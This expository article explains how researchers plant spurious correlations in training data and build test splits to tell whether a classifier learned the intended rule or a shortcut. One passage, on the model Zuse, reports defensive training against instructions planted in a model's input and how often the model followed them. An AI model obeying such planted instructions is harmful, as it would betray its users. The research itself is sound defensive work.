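# Planted spurious correlations as a test of whether a classifier learned causal rules or associations

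## Why an ordinary test set cannot tell a causal rule from an association

A planted spurious correlation is a misleading pattern that researchers deliberately put into training data to find out what a machine-learning model learns from that data. They take a classification task, add an irrelevant feature that predicts the right answer throughout training, then test the model on data in which the feature no longer predicts it. A model that learned the rule behind the answers should still answer correctly, while one that learned the added pattern should make errors that the researchers can predict. They need such experiments because both models can do equally well on an ordinary test set, which most of machine learning relies on.

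### Training and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph or a product review, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The correct class for an input is its label, y. Some process in the world produces inputs together with their labels, and the joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) sets out the usual assumption that every example is drawn independently from this same distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed).

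A developer wants a function with a low average error over P, but has only a sample of n examples from it. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, puts the sample in place of the distribution and picks the function with the lowest average loss:

f̂ = the f that minimizes (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Its formula contains inputs and labels but nothing about why an input has its label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) points out that any statistical correlation is admissible when accurate prediction is the only goal.

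To check a classifier, the developer splits the examples at random before training, fits the classifier on one part (the training set) and measures its accuracy on the rest (the test set). This catches a classifier that has only memorized its examples. But a random split gives both parts the same regularities, including unwanted ones.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three work on held-out images from the same source. The researchers trained a small network, which learned to classify by location.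 Its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between location and class. This link is a spurious correlation because it can change while the rule that determines the label stays the same. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and works only while that correlation holds.

A line of arithmetic shows why a larger test set would not have helped. Two classifiers f and g can differ in accuracy only through inputs on which they give different answers, so

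|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(X) ≠ g(X)).

If the distribution never produces a star in a moon's position, the shape rule and the location rule always give the same label, so the right-hand side is zero.

Learning theory's guarantees have the same limit, since they bound error only on the training distribution. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n training examples. If that rule takes k bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error under the training distribution is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.7%. The bound applies to shortcuts as well as intended rules, and this learner picks the shortcut when it has the shorter description. The paper gives the example of recognizing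 strings of zeros followed by equally many ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two classifies every such string correctly but wrongly rejects 000111.

### Cause, cue and intervention

The joint distribution of variables does not determine what causes what. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. Knocking out gene A weakens the trait because gene A is a cause of it, but knocking out gene B does not change the trait because gene B only shares a cause with it. Someone who only measures gene activity to predict the trait can use either gene. The difference appears under an intervention such as a knockout, which sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. One variable has a causal effect on another if setting it to different values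 changes the distribution of the other.

For a test with a planted cue, a small graph is enough:

```
intended feature ─────────▶ label
                              ┆
                              ┆  common cause or selection
                              ┆
                         planted cue
```

The classifier's input contains both the intended feature and the planted cue. The solid arrow stands for the rule that the experimenter wants the classifier to learn, under which the intended feature determines the label. No arrow runs from the cue to the label. The dashed line stands for an association without causation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses the same convention.

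A feature can predict a label without causing it when a common cause influences both. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that reads clinical notes from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see a disease and in how their staff write, so formatting habits predict the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues report a real case in which a pneumonia detector had learned to identify particular hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

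Selection creates an association between the label and the cue when both affect whether an example enters the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which most pictures of cows happen to show green pasture, most pictures of camels show desert, and a network learns to classify the landscape. Researchers who plant a cue create the association themselves, for instance by choosing which pictures to keep.

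Suppose someone cuts a cow out of its pasture and pastes it onto sand. This changes only the cue. The correct label is still "cow", but the prediction may change. A cue can therefore have a causal effect on the prediction without having one on the label, and the experiments test for the effect on the prediction. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant to the cue if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all cue values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with the cue set to z. Some scores estimate the size of the cue's effect on the prediction directly, but plain accuracy can also reveal it if the test contains the right examples.

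### Two rules on four kinds of picture

The table compares a rule that goes by the animal, which is the intended feature, with a rule that goes by the background, which is the cue. It lists their answers for every combination of animal and background, to show on which examples the two rules give different answers.

| | Background: pasture | Background: desert |
|---|---|---|
| Animal: cow | In training. Animal rule: cow. Background rule: cow. | Not in training. Animal rule: cow. Background rule: camel. |
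| Animal: camel | Not in training. Animal rule: camel. Background rule: cow. | In training. Animal rule: camel. Background rule: camel. |

Each cell combines one label with one value of the misleading feature. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls such a combination a group. The cow in the desert and the camel in the pasture are conflict examples, in which the cue and the intended feature point to different labels. The same four cells can hold text. In a 2026 experiment, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a language model was fine-tuned on Spanish code and English prose and then sorted Spanish prose and English code by language.

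In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) prove the general version for any number of features and classes. Rules that follow different features can all be perfect on the training cells. But no classifier can be perfect for two features across the full table, because it can give only one answer to a conflict example. With L classes, a classifier that follows one feature perfectly has an accuracy of 1/L for every other feature, averaged over all cells, which is 50% here.

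Many training sets contain a few conflict examples. If animal and background agree in 95% of the pictures, a rule that uses only the background scores 95% on an ordinary test set. The best rule that uses only the animal scores close to 100% if every animal is in plain view, but perhaps 90% if many are distant or the labelers made mistakes. Which rule scores higher therefore depends on how well the intended feature predicts the labels compared with the cue.

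When a causal rule and an association score equally well on the test set, incidental details of training determine which one the classifier learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers with equally strong held-out performance. They found that changing the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things like a network's starting weights, could change how the classifier behaved on other data without changing its held-out score. They treat separately the cases where the best possible score requires the spurious feature. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may carry information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image lacks, so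 a classifier that ignored it would score lower.

In a case like that, the worse rule scores higher on the ordinary test. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They planted cues in three text-classification data sets by three mechanisms, then compared ERM with the method proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which penalizes reliance on features whose link to the label varies between batches of training data. In all nine combinations, ERM was more accurate on ordinary held-out data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but less accurate once the researchers reversed the cue, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

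One task was to predict whether readers had found an Amazon book review helpful, with an inserted word as the cue. ERM scored 81.4% on the ordinary test, against 75.8% for the method it was compared with, but only 11.7% against 67.2% on the reversed test. The researchers had first added 20% noise to the labels and then matched the cue to the noisy labels, much as in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors. The cue therefore held information about the label that the review did not. They trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to larger systems, but the ranking will reverse whenever the cue is informative enough.

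### Planting a cue and breaking its link

To find out which rule a classifier uses, an experimenter has to look at its predictions on combinations of cue and label that were absent or rare in training. The experimenter plants a cue that predicts the label in the training data, trains the classifier as usual, tests it on data where the cue no longer predicts the label, and records whether its predictions follow the cue or the label. The rest of the task should stay the same, since any other change could also lower accuracy.

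The best-known early case of this reasoning is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to the questioner's posture, which tensed as the taps neared the correct number and relaxed when they reached it. At the public shows this cue had always accompanied the right answer, so no number of further shows could have established whether Hans was doing arithmetic or following the cue.

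Yang and colleagues ran six tests of this design on small language models. The models evaluated nested expressions in arithmetic modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) gives 7, because 2 doubles to 4, 4 squared is 16, which becomes 6, and 6 plus 1 is 7. One model wrote out every step in a single text and had all of that text as input. Another model of the same architecture handled each sub-expression in a separate text, without access to the rest. In one test, the researchers arranged the training expressions so that a value from deep inside the calculation equaled the final answer. Both models scored 100% on held-out expressions with the same coincidence. When the researchers removed the coincidence, the model that worked on isolated sub-expressions, where the planted value did not appear, still scored 87.3%. The model with the full text fell to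 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted value.

The 92.7% is the more informative of the last two figures. Low accuracy alone could mean that the new expressions were harder, whereas answers that match the cue show what the model was using. In another of the six tests, the full-text model's accuracy fell to 1.0% but only 79.7% of its answers matched the cue, so at least 19% followed neither the calculation nor the cue.

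### What "learned a causal rule" means

Here, a classifier has learned a causal rule if its predictions depend on the feature that determines the label and stay the same when only the cue changes. This definition describes how outputs depend on inputs and does not imply that the classifier can reason about causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen distinguish observing a system, intervening on it, and asking what would have happened if something had been different. A cow classifier only takes a picture and returns a label, whether it relies on the animal or the grass, so it cannot answer questions about interventions or about what would have happened.

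The intended feature also doesn't have to cause the label in the world. In one task, Grunenwald and colleagues had classifiers tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Genre shapes the words of a description, so the classifier infers a cause from its effect, but it still uses the intended feature if it relies on the plot. The solid arrow in the graph represents the experimenter's rule for the right answer, whichever way causation runs outside the experiment.

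Choosing the intended feature is also a decision. Veitch and colleagues leave it to each analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious, since using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable in one application and not in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls a link between a feature and the label spurious if people do not expect it to hold in the same form in later data. If a classifier only ever received images of cows on pasture and camels in deserts, relying on the background would not reduce its accuracy. A planted cue shows what the classifier will do if that pattern breaks, but not how likely it is to break, which depends on where people use the classifier.

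## How the misleading training set is built

An experimenter can make a cue predict the label in four ways: selecting which existing examples to keep, editing inputs, assembling new inputs, or simulating every variable from a known causal graph. Selecting existing examples keeps the inputs realistic, but other features may change along with the cue. Simulation gives the experimenter full control, but the inputs may look nothing like real photographs or documents.

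### Resampling labeled data

This method needs a data set with two annotations per example, the label y and an attribute z that will serve as the cue. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, applied it to Twitter users. Their classifiers had to tell from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, and the cue was the writer's gender. A bias parameter b sets the strength of the link:

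p(y = 1 | z = 1) = b

The researchers drew users without replacement so that the sample met this condition, using one value of b for the training set and another for the test set. They did not alter any label or text.

In a sample of 1,000 documents with b = 0.9, for example, 500 documents have y = 1 and 500 have z = 1. Of the 500 with z = 1, 450 have y = 1 and 50 have y = 0. The other 50 documents with y = 1 have z = 0, which leaves 450 documents with both y = 0 and z = 0.

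| | z = 1 | z = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| y = 0 | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The correlation between y and z is (450 · 450 − 50 · 50) / (500 · 500) = 0.8. When both variables are balanced, this formula reduces to 2b − 1. Setting b to 0.1 in the test split therefore reverses the correlation to −0.8, and the four groups hold 50, 450, 450 and 50 documents. A classifier that predicts the city from gender alone scores 90% on the training split and 10% on the test split.

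Landeiro and Culotta also kept p(y) and p(z) the same in both splits, so that only the link between them changed. Suppose a classifier ignores gender and gets 90% of the New Yorkers right but only 70% of the Angelenos. It scores 80% on balanced data. If New Yorkers made up a fifth of the test split, it would score 74%, and the researchers could mistake the drop for reliance on the cue. Changing the share of women could cause the same mistake if women's tweets were easier or harder to classify.

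The method uses up data quickly. If the four groups in a pool are equally large, a balanced sample with b = 0.9 can use at most 56% of the pool before the two most heavily sampled groups run out. Real pools are usually less even. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, resampled clinical notes from the University of Washington and the MIMIC intensive-care database. The label was whether a note documented drug abuse, as 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes did. The researchers wanted 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes for each of 3,417 combinations of source shares and drug-abuse rates, but could draw only 1,287 of them. If 90% of both splits came from MIMIC, for example, they would need 2,250 MIMIC notes, and there are only 1,877.

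The exact cue is also hard to identify. Gender affects many words in a person's tweets, and some of those words may also reflect age or occupation. A fall in accuracy shows that the classifier used something connected with gender, but not which words it used.

The same approach works for photographs if a person or a model can label the backgrounds. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to sort photographs of birds and dogs by background. For each class they kept 10,000 photographs with the typical background and 500 with the other one. A network trained from scratch recognized 86.3% of waterbirds on water but 12.5% on land, and 89.9% of small dogs indoors but 8.3% outdoors. Some photographs may be in the wrong group because CLIP can mislabel backgrounds.

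Selecting examples can plant a misleading pattern even without a second annotation. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of keeping only math problems whose answers lie between 1 and 5. A language model trained on these problems may learn to guess numbers in that range.

### Editing the inputs

An experimenter who adds the cue to the inputs knows exactly what it is and which examples have it. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023), Dagaev, Roads and colleagues edited CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained networks to distinguish two classes at a time. Their local shortcut was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, which simulated cues like a marker in the corner of an X-ray. The global shortcut was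 a faint mask of random noise over the whole picture. They generated one mask per class and added it unchanged to pictures of that class.

Each cue appeared in a randomly chosen 30% of the training pictures. With either cue, ordinary training produced networks that were very accurate on test pictures carrying the cue for their own class and much less accurate on those carrying the cue for the other class.

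In text, the cue is often an added word. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in movie reviews. It traced the names' effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. These heads pushed the model toward a label before it had processed the whole review.

Editing can also plant the intended feature itself. In one task from *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), each review gets a short prefix. The intended feature is the word "film" instead of "movie" in that prefix, and the cue is an "A" at its start. "Film review:" has only the intended feature, "A movie review:" has only the cue, "A film review:" has both, and "Movie review:" has neither. Any review can take any of the four prefixes, so no group runs short of examples.

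The edit can give the model information that the experimenter did not mean to reveal. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a language model for choosing among given options, describes such a case. The developers wanted a model to ignore instructions planted in its input, so they added notes to the training data that each named an option. The model went from following such notes 37.6% of the time to 0.2%. But its accuracy was 81.7% with a note and 75.6% without one. Every note had named a wrong option, so the model could learn to rule that option out.

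In a later run, the developers let some notes name the right option and left out reordered copies of the examples. The model followed 16.8% of the notes, against a baseline of 9.6%, and the notes lowered its accuracy from 75.5% to 71.9%. These results are a better measure of whether the model ignores the notes, even though they look worse.

An edit can also change the picture so much that the test no longer isolates the cue. Dagaev and colleagues repainted Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, giving each class its own artistic style. A network trained on the repainted pictures scored 88.0% on new pictures in the same styles and 0.5%, which is chance, on ordinary photographs. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the photographs rather than from reliance on style. A network trained on ordinary photographs, where style was never linked to class, also dropped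 from 41.4% on ordinary photographs to 2.2% on repainted ones.

### Compositing and generating inputs

Backgrounds are harder to edit than corner pixels, so researchers often assemble the whole image instead. The best-known example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) from two existing image collections. They cut birds out of one collection, which came with pixel-level outlines, and pasted them onto scenes from the other, showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

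An image network they trained in the ordinary way (ERM) averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups. The average weights the groups by their shares of the training set, so the rare groups barely affect it. By 2023 Joshi and colleagues had raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 80.1% by using data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and stopping training early.

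Sagawa and colleagues made their bird images by compositing, so they could put as many birds as they needed into the rare groups of the test set. They could not do this with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair color is the label and gender is the cue. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

The supply of outlined birds limits the training set to 4,795 pictures. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56. If those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, the set has about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, so a classifier that favors the more common class will make extra mistakes on waterbirds whatever the background. The set is also too small for a network to learn much about birds from scratch. Joshi and colleagues found that without pretrained weights, worst-group accuracy was near chance even when the groups were balanced.

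Text-to-image models let researchers make as many pictures as they need. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of four dog breeds in six locations. They filled in a prompt template with a breed, location, fur color, pose and time of day, and Stable Diffusion generated a picture from each prompt. Some of the pictures had no dog in them, so the researchers used a second model to caption every picture and kept only those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog". The finished benchmark has 152,064 images, divided equally among the breeds.

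In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background in most training pictures and shares a second background with the other breeds in the rest. There are two training environments, which differ in the strength of the link. This is the version that the researchers call hard:

| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | Mountain |
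| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | Snow |
| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | Desert |
| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | Jungle |

In the test set, each breed appears against a background that was paired with a different breed in training, so a classifier that relies on the background gets every test picture wrong. The observed errors are consistent with this. The most common mistake was labeling dachshunds as labradors, and the test dachshunds stand in snow, as most of the labradors did in training.

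The many-to-many design links a pair of breeds with a pair of backgrounds. In its hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches in one training environment and in snow in the other, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and then in deserts. The test swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds. In training, the background narrows the choice to two breeds, and only the dog's appearance distinguishes them. A classifier that used the background to choose the pair and the dog to choose within it would classify every training image correctly but score 0% in the test, because it would always choose the pair that doesn't include the right breed.

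The table gives test accuracies in percent for two image networks, ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet50. The last column shows the best result among ERM and five methods designed to make classifiers more robust. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Design and level | ERM, ResNet18 | ERM, ResNet50 | Best of six methods, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2 | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
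| One-to-one, hard | 65.7 | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4 | 53.1 | 67.8 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0 | 58.7 | 68.9 |

All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by testing combinations on an ERM classifier and offer no theory of why some are harder. The order does not always hold, since ResNet50 with ERM did worse on the medium many-to-many set than on the hard one.

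Generated pictures may also contain cues that nobody planted. If Stable Diffusion tended to draw bulldogs smaller in jungles than on mountains, size would be correlated with background, and searching the captions for "dog" would not reveal it.

### Simulating every variable

A simulation avoids hidden cues because the experimenter writes down how every variable arises. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has an example that needs only four lines, where U and Z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1:

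```
intended feature = U + noise
cue              = s · Z + noise
Y                = 2U + Z + noise
s                = +1 in training, −1 in the test
```

The model has to predict the number Y instead of a class, and Z is the common cause that links the cue to Y. After the sign flip, the average squared error of ERM was about 18 times as large as in training, and a larger training set did not help. This is because the model learns in training to use the cue as a stand-in for Z, so after the flip it subtracts Z where it should add it. If the noise in the features is small, its prediction is off by about 2Z, and the average square of 2Z is 4 regardless of the size of the training set. The factor of 18 is specific to this simulation because it depends on how much noise the simulation contains.

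Another advantage is that the best possible classifier is known. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) simulate two features that both predict a label y, which is −1 or +1. They draw each feature from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1. The value of μ determines the feature's predictivity, which is how often its sign matches the label. For example, a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%.

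The researchers then separately set each feature's "availability", or how easy it is to extract. They multiply each feature by a chosen factor and by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then add the two results to get the input. A larger factor makes a feature take up more of the input but doesn't make it predict the label any better. Unlike with photographs, the researchers can calculate how much a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the cue in any such data set, so they can tell justified use from excessive use.

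*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes the Spurious-Motif benchmark, which contains 18,000 networks of nodes and links. Each network joins a motif, the part that matters for the class, to an irrelevant base. A parameter b controls how strongly the base type correlates with the motif type in the training set. In the test set, b is set to 1/3, which makes the two independent.

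Simulations don't show whether real inputs behave the same way. Hermann and colleagues moved closer to real inputs by representing their two features as the colors of a circle and a square in an image. The size of each shape served as the multiplying factor.

### Settings that change the result

Whichever method they use, designers must choose how strong the correlation is. The stronger it is, the less accuracy a classifier gains in training by learning anything besides the cue. The gain is at most 10 percentage points when b = 0.9 in Landeiro and Culotta's design, and at most 5 on Waterbirds.

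The share of examples that carry the cue is a separate choice. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dagaev and colleagues, the colored line always indicated the correct class when present, but 70% of the pictures had no line. With two classes, a classifier that used the line and otherwise guessed would score 65%, so to do better it had to learn something about the objects too.

Label noise can make the cue the better predictor, as in Colored MNIST, and it also contaminates small groups. Joshi and colleagues built a set of handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own background color in 99.5% of its pictures. A class of 10,000 pictures then has only 50 conflict examples. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the class also contains about 10 pictures from other classes, which have both the wrong digit and the wrong color. With that much noise, worst-group accuracy fell from 76.8% to 64.2% for a training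 method that samples all groups equally.

How easy the cue is to detect can matter more than any of these factors. In the same digit experiments, the researchers varied the size of the colored patch while keeping the correlation at 99.5%. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large patch, 66.0% with a medium one and 97.0% with a small one. Scattering a fixed number of colored pixels over a wider area also made the cue harder to learn, raising worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 86.4%. A classifier that passes a test with a faint cue may therefore fail the same test with a more obvious one.

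Designers can also make the intended feature harder to extract. In one task from the 2023 study on reinforcement learning, the intended feature was whether the number of spaces near the start of the text was even, which the model had practically no chance of picking up.

The number of environments matters mainly for training methods that compare them. ERM pools all the data, so if the two environments of one-to-one Spawrious are equally large, it in effect trains on a single set with a 92% link. A method like the one in *Invariant Risk Minimization* needs at least two environments, and here it can use the difference between 97% and 87% as a sign that the link is unstable.

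### Partial and perfect planting

Partial planting leaves some conflict examples in the training data, like the 5% of Waterbirds images on the wrong background, while perfect planting leaves none. The many-to-many version of Spawrious uses perfect planting, because the pair of backgrounds always matches the pair of breeds. The training set of Spanish code and English prose in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* does too.

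After perfect planting, the cue rule and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, so the test shows only which of them the training procedure tends to pick. The colored lines in CIFAR-10 have a less obvious version of this problem. Some training pictures have no line, so the network benefits from learning about the objects. But no training picture has a line that indicates the wrong class, so the data do not determine how to classify a picture when its line and object disagree.

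With partial planting, the intended rule fits the training data better than the cue does, because following the cue gives the wrong label on conflict examples. But a network can correct these errors without learning the rule. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet scored 60.0% on new pictures from the worst group. It had apparently memorized many of the exceptions. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorization, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training pictures and to 21.3% on new ones. A few conflict examples therefore do not guarantee that a classifier will learn the intended feature.

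### Sorting an existing data set

All these methods require the experimenter to know what the cue is. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) tried to avoid this requirement by sorting existing text data into biased examples, which a model can probably get right through some shortcut, and anti-biased examples, on which shortcuts probably fail. They trained only on the biased examples and tested only on the anti-biased ones.

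They tried three ways of sorting on four data sets. The task in one data set is to recognize duplicate questions, and in the other three it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two language models lost, on average, on the anti-biased test examples when they trained on the biased part instead of the full training set.

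| How the method picks anti-biased examples | Loss, RoBERTa-large | Loss, DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model gives the right answer low probability throughout training | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| A model that receives only part of the input, such as one of the two sentences, does badly | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| The example's label is rare among examples that a model represents similarly | 32.5 | 31.1 |

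The largest fall was on duplicate questions with the third way of sorting, where RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 31.3%. A random training subset of the same size gave 71.8%, so the fall was not due to having less training data. The model had still learned the task, since its accuracy on the ordinary test set only fell from 92.0% to an average of 88.3% across the three kinds of biased training set.

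The comparison with full training is essential because the anti-biased examples are hard in themselves. On one sentence-pair data set, fully trained RoBERTa scored 90.4% on the ordinary test set but only 59.9% on the test examples picked for their low probability. Some of these examples may be ambiguous or mislabeled. The anti-biased part is also small, at 13% to 21% of the original test sets. Since the method never identifies a cue, nobody can check whether the wrong answers are the ones that relying on a particular cue would produce.

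Reif and Schwartz also moved gradually from perfect toward partial planting by returning anti-biased examples to the training set. Returning 20% of them closed about half of the gap. Returning more helped much less, and with 70% returned, accuracy was still lower than with full training. Two standard techniques for reducing bias, applied to the biased training sets alone, raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

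## How the test set is built and what its accuracy shows

An experimenter can choose how the cue and the label go together in the test data independently of the training data, as Landeiro and Culotta did by giving each split its own bias parameter. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) write down what may change between the two. Their example is a set of short biographies, where the label Y is the person's occupation and the cue S is gender. X_Y stands for the content that bears on the label, such as job duties, and X for the whole text:

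P_test = P(Y) · P_test(S | Y) · P(X_Y | Y) · P(X | X_Y, S)

The test set differs from the training set only in the second factor, how often each gender appears with each occupation. The mix of occupations, the job duties and the way gender shows up in names and pronouns stay the same.

### Five kinds of test split

| Split | Link between cue and label | What its accuracy isolates | What it leaves open |
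|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | As in training | Whether the classifier learned the task by any route | Which route it learned |
| Balanced | None, because every cue value is equally common with every label | Performance when the cue carries no information | Whether errors come from the cue or from a poor grasp of the task |
| Reversed | The cue points to a wrong label | Behavior when the cue and the intended feature disagree | Whether the test inputs are harder in other ways |
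| Cue removed | The input has no cue | How far the classifier gets on the intended feature alone | What it does when the two disagree |
| Unseen cue values | New values with no link to the label | Whether performance depends on the familiar values | Whether novelty itself causes errors |

The aligned split comes first because a classifier that fails it has not learned the task, so its scores on the other splits mean little. Hidayat (2026), a bachelor's thesis titled *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, leaves out results from larger networks that scored below 90% on the aligned split.

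Differences between splits are easiest to interpret when the splits share their inputs. Matton and colleagues make their aligned, balanced and reversed splits from the same test examples. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) similarly planted a sound in the recordings of one class, then compared the classifier's performance on a test set with the sound and one without it. The recordings of all other classes were identical in both sets. The shortcut counted as learned only if the classifier did significantly better with the sound than without it (p < 0.05).

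However, testing only on images without the cue can fail to reveal a shortcut. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with colored lines, for example, a network may do well on pictures without a line and still rely on the line when there is one.

In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a small patch on some of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10's training set, then measured accuracy on dogs without the patch and on ships with it. Both accuracies fell as the share of patched dogs in training rose. The drop for dogs suggests that the network had learned to rely on the patch to recognize them, and the drop for ships suggests that the patch could override a ship's appearance.

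Hidayat's thesis shows that accuracy can differ between reversed cues and unseen ones. Its images are black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs, and each digit has its own set of photographs in training. One test split shuffles which digits these photographs go with, and another uses new photographs. With four training photographs per digit, a small network scored 37.5% on the shuffled split and 45.7% on the new photographs. Averaging the predictions of eight such networks raised the scores to 42.1% and 67.6%.

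The shuffled split was probably harder than the split with unseen values because a familiar photograph points to a particular wrong digit and a new one does not. But new photographs can also cause errors simply because they are new. Accuracy on unseen values mixes these two effects, so Hidayat bases the conclusions about shortcuts on the shuffled split.

### The gap between aligned and reversed accuracy

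Suppose a classifier with two classes follows the cue on 40% of inputs. On the other 60% it applies the intended rule and is right 95% of the time. Following the cue is always right in the aligned split, right half the time in the balanced split and always wrong in the reversed split:

```
aligned   0.40 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.97
balanced  0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.77
reversed  0.40 × 0.0 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57
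```

The accuracy gap is the aligned score minus the reversed score. If q is the share of inputs on which the classifier follows the cue and r is its accuracy on the rest, then

gap = [q + (1 − q)r] − (1 − q)r = q,

which is 40 percentage points here. A second classifier might ignore the cue and simply be right 77% of the time. It scores 77% on all three splits. The balanced split gives both classifiers the same score, although one has a shortcut and the other is just mediocre, so a single accuracy figure cannot identify the rule.

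The formula holds only if the classifier applies the intended rule equally well in both splits. Otherwise

gap = q + (1 − q)(r_aligned − r_reversed).

If swapping the cue leaves visible traces that reduce r from 95% to 85%, the first classifier scores 51% on the reversed split and the gap grows to 46 points. A classifier that never uses the cue would still have a gap of 10 points.

The cue also has to be fully aligned in one split and fully reversed in the other. If it matches the label in 90% of one split and 10% of the other (bias parameters of 0.9 and 0.1), the gap is only 0.8q, or 32 points, and the experimenter has to divide by 0.8 to recover the 40%.

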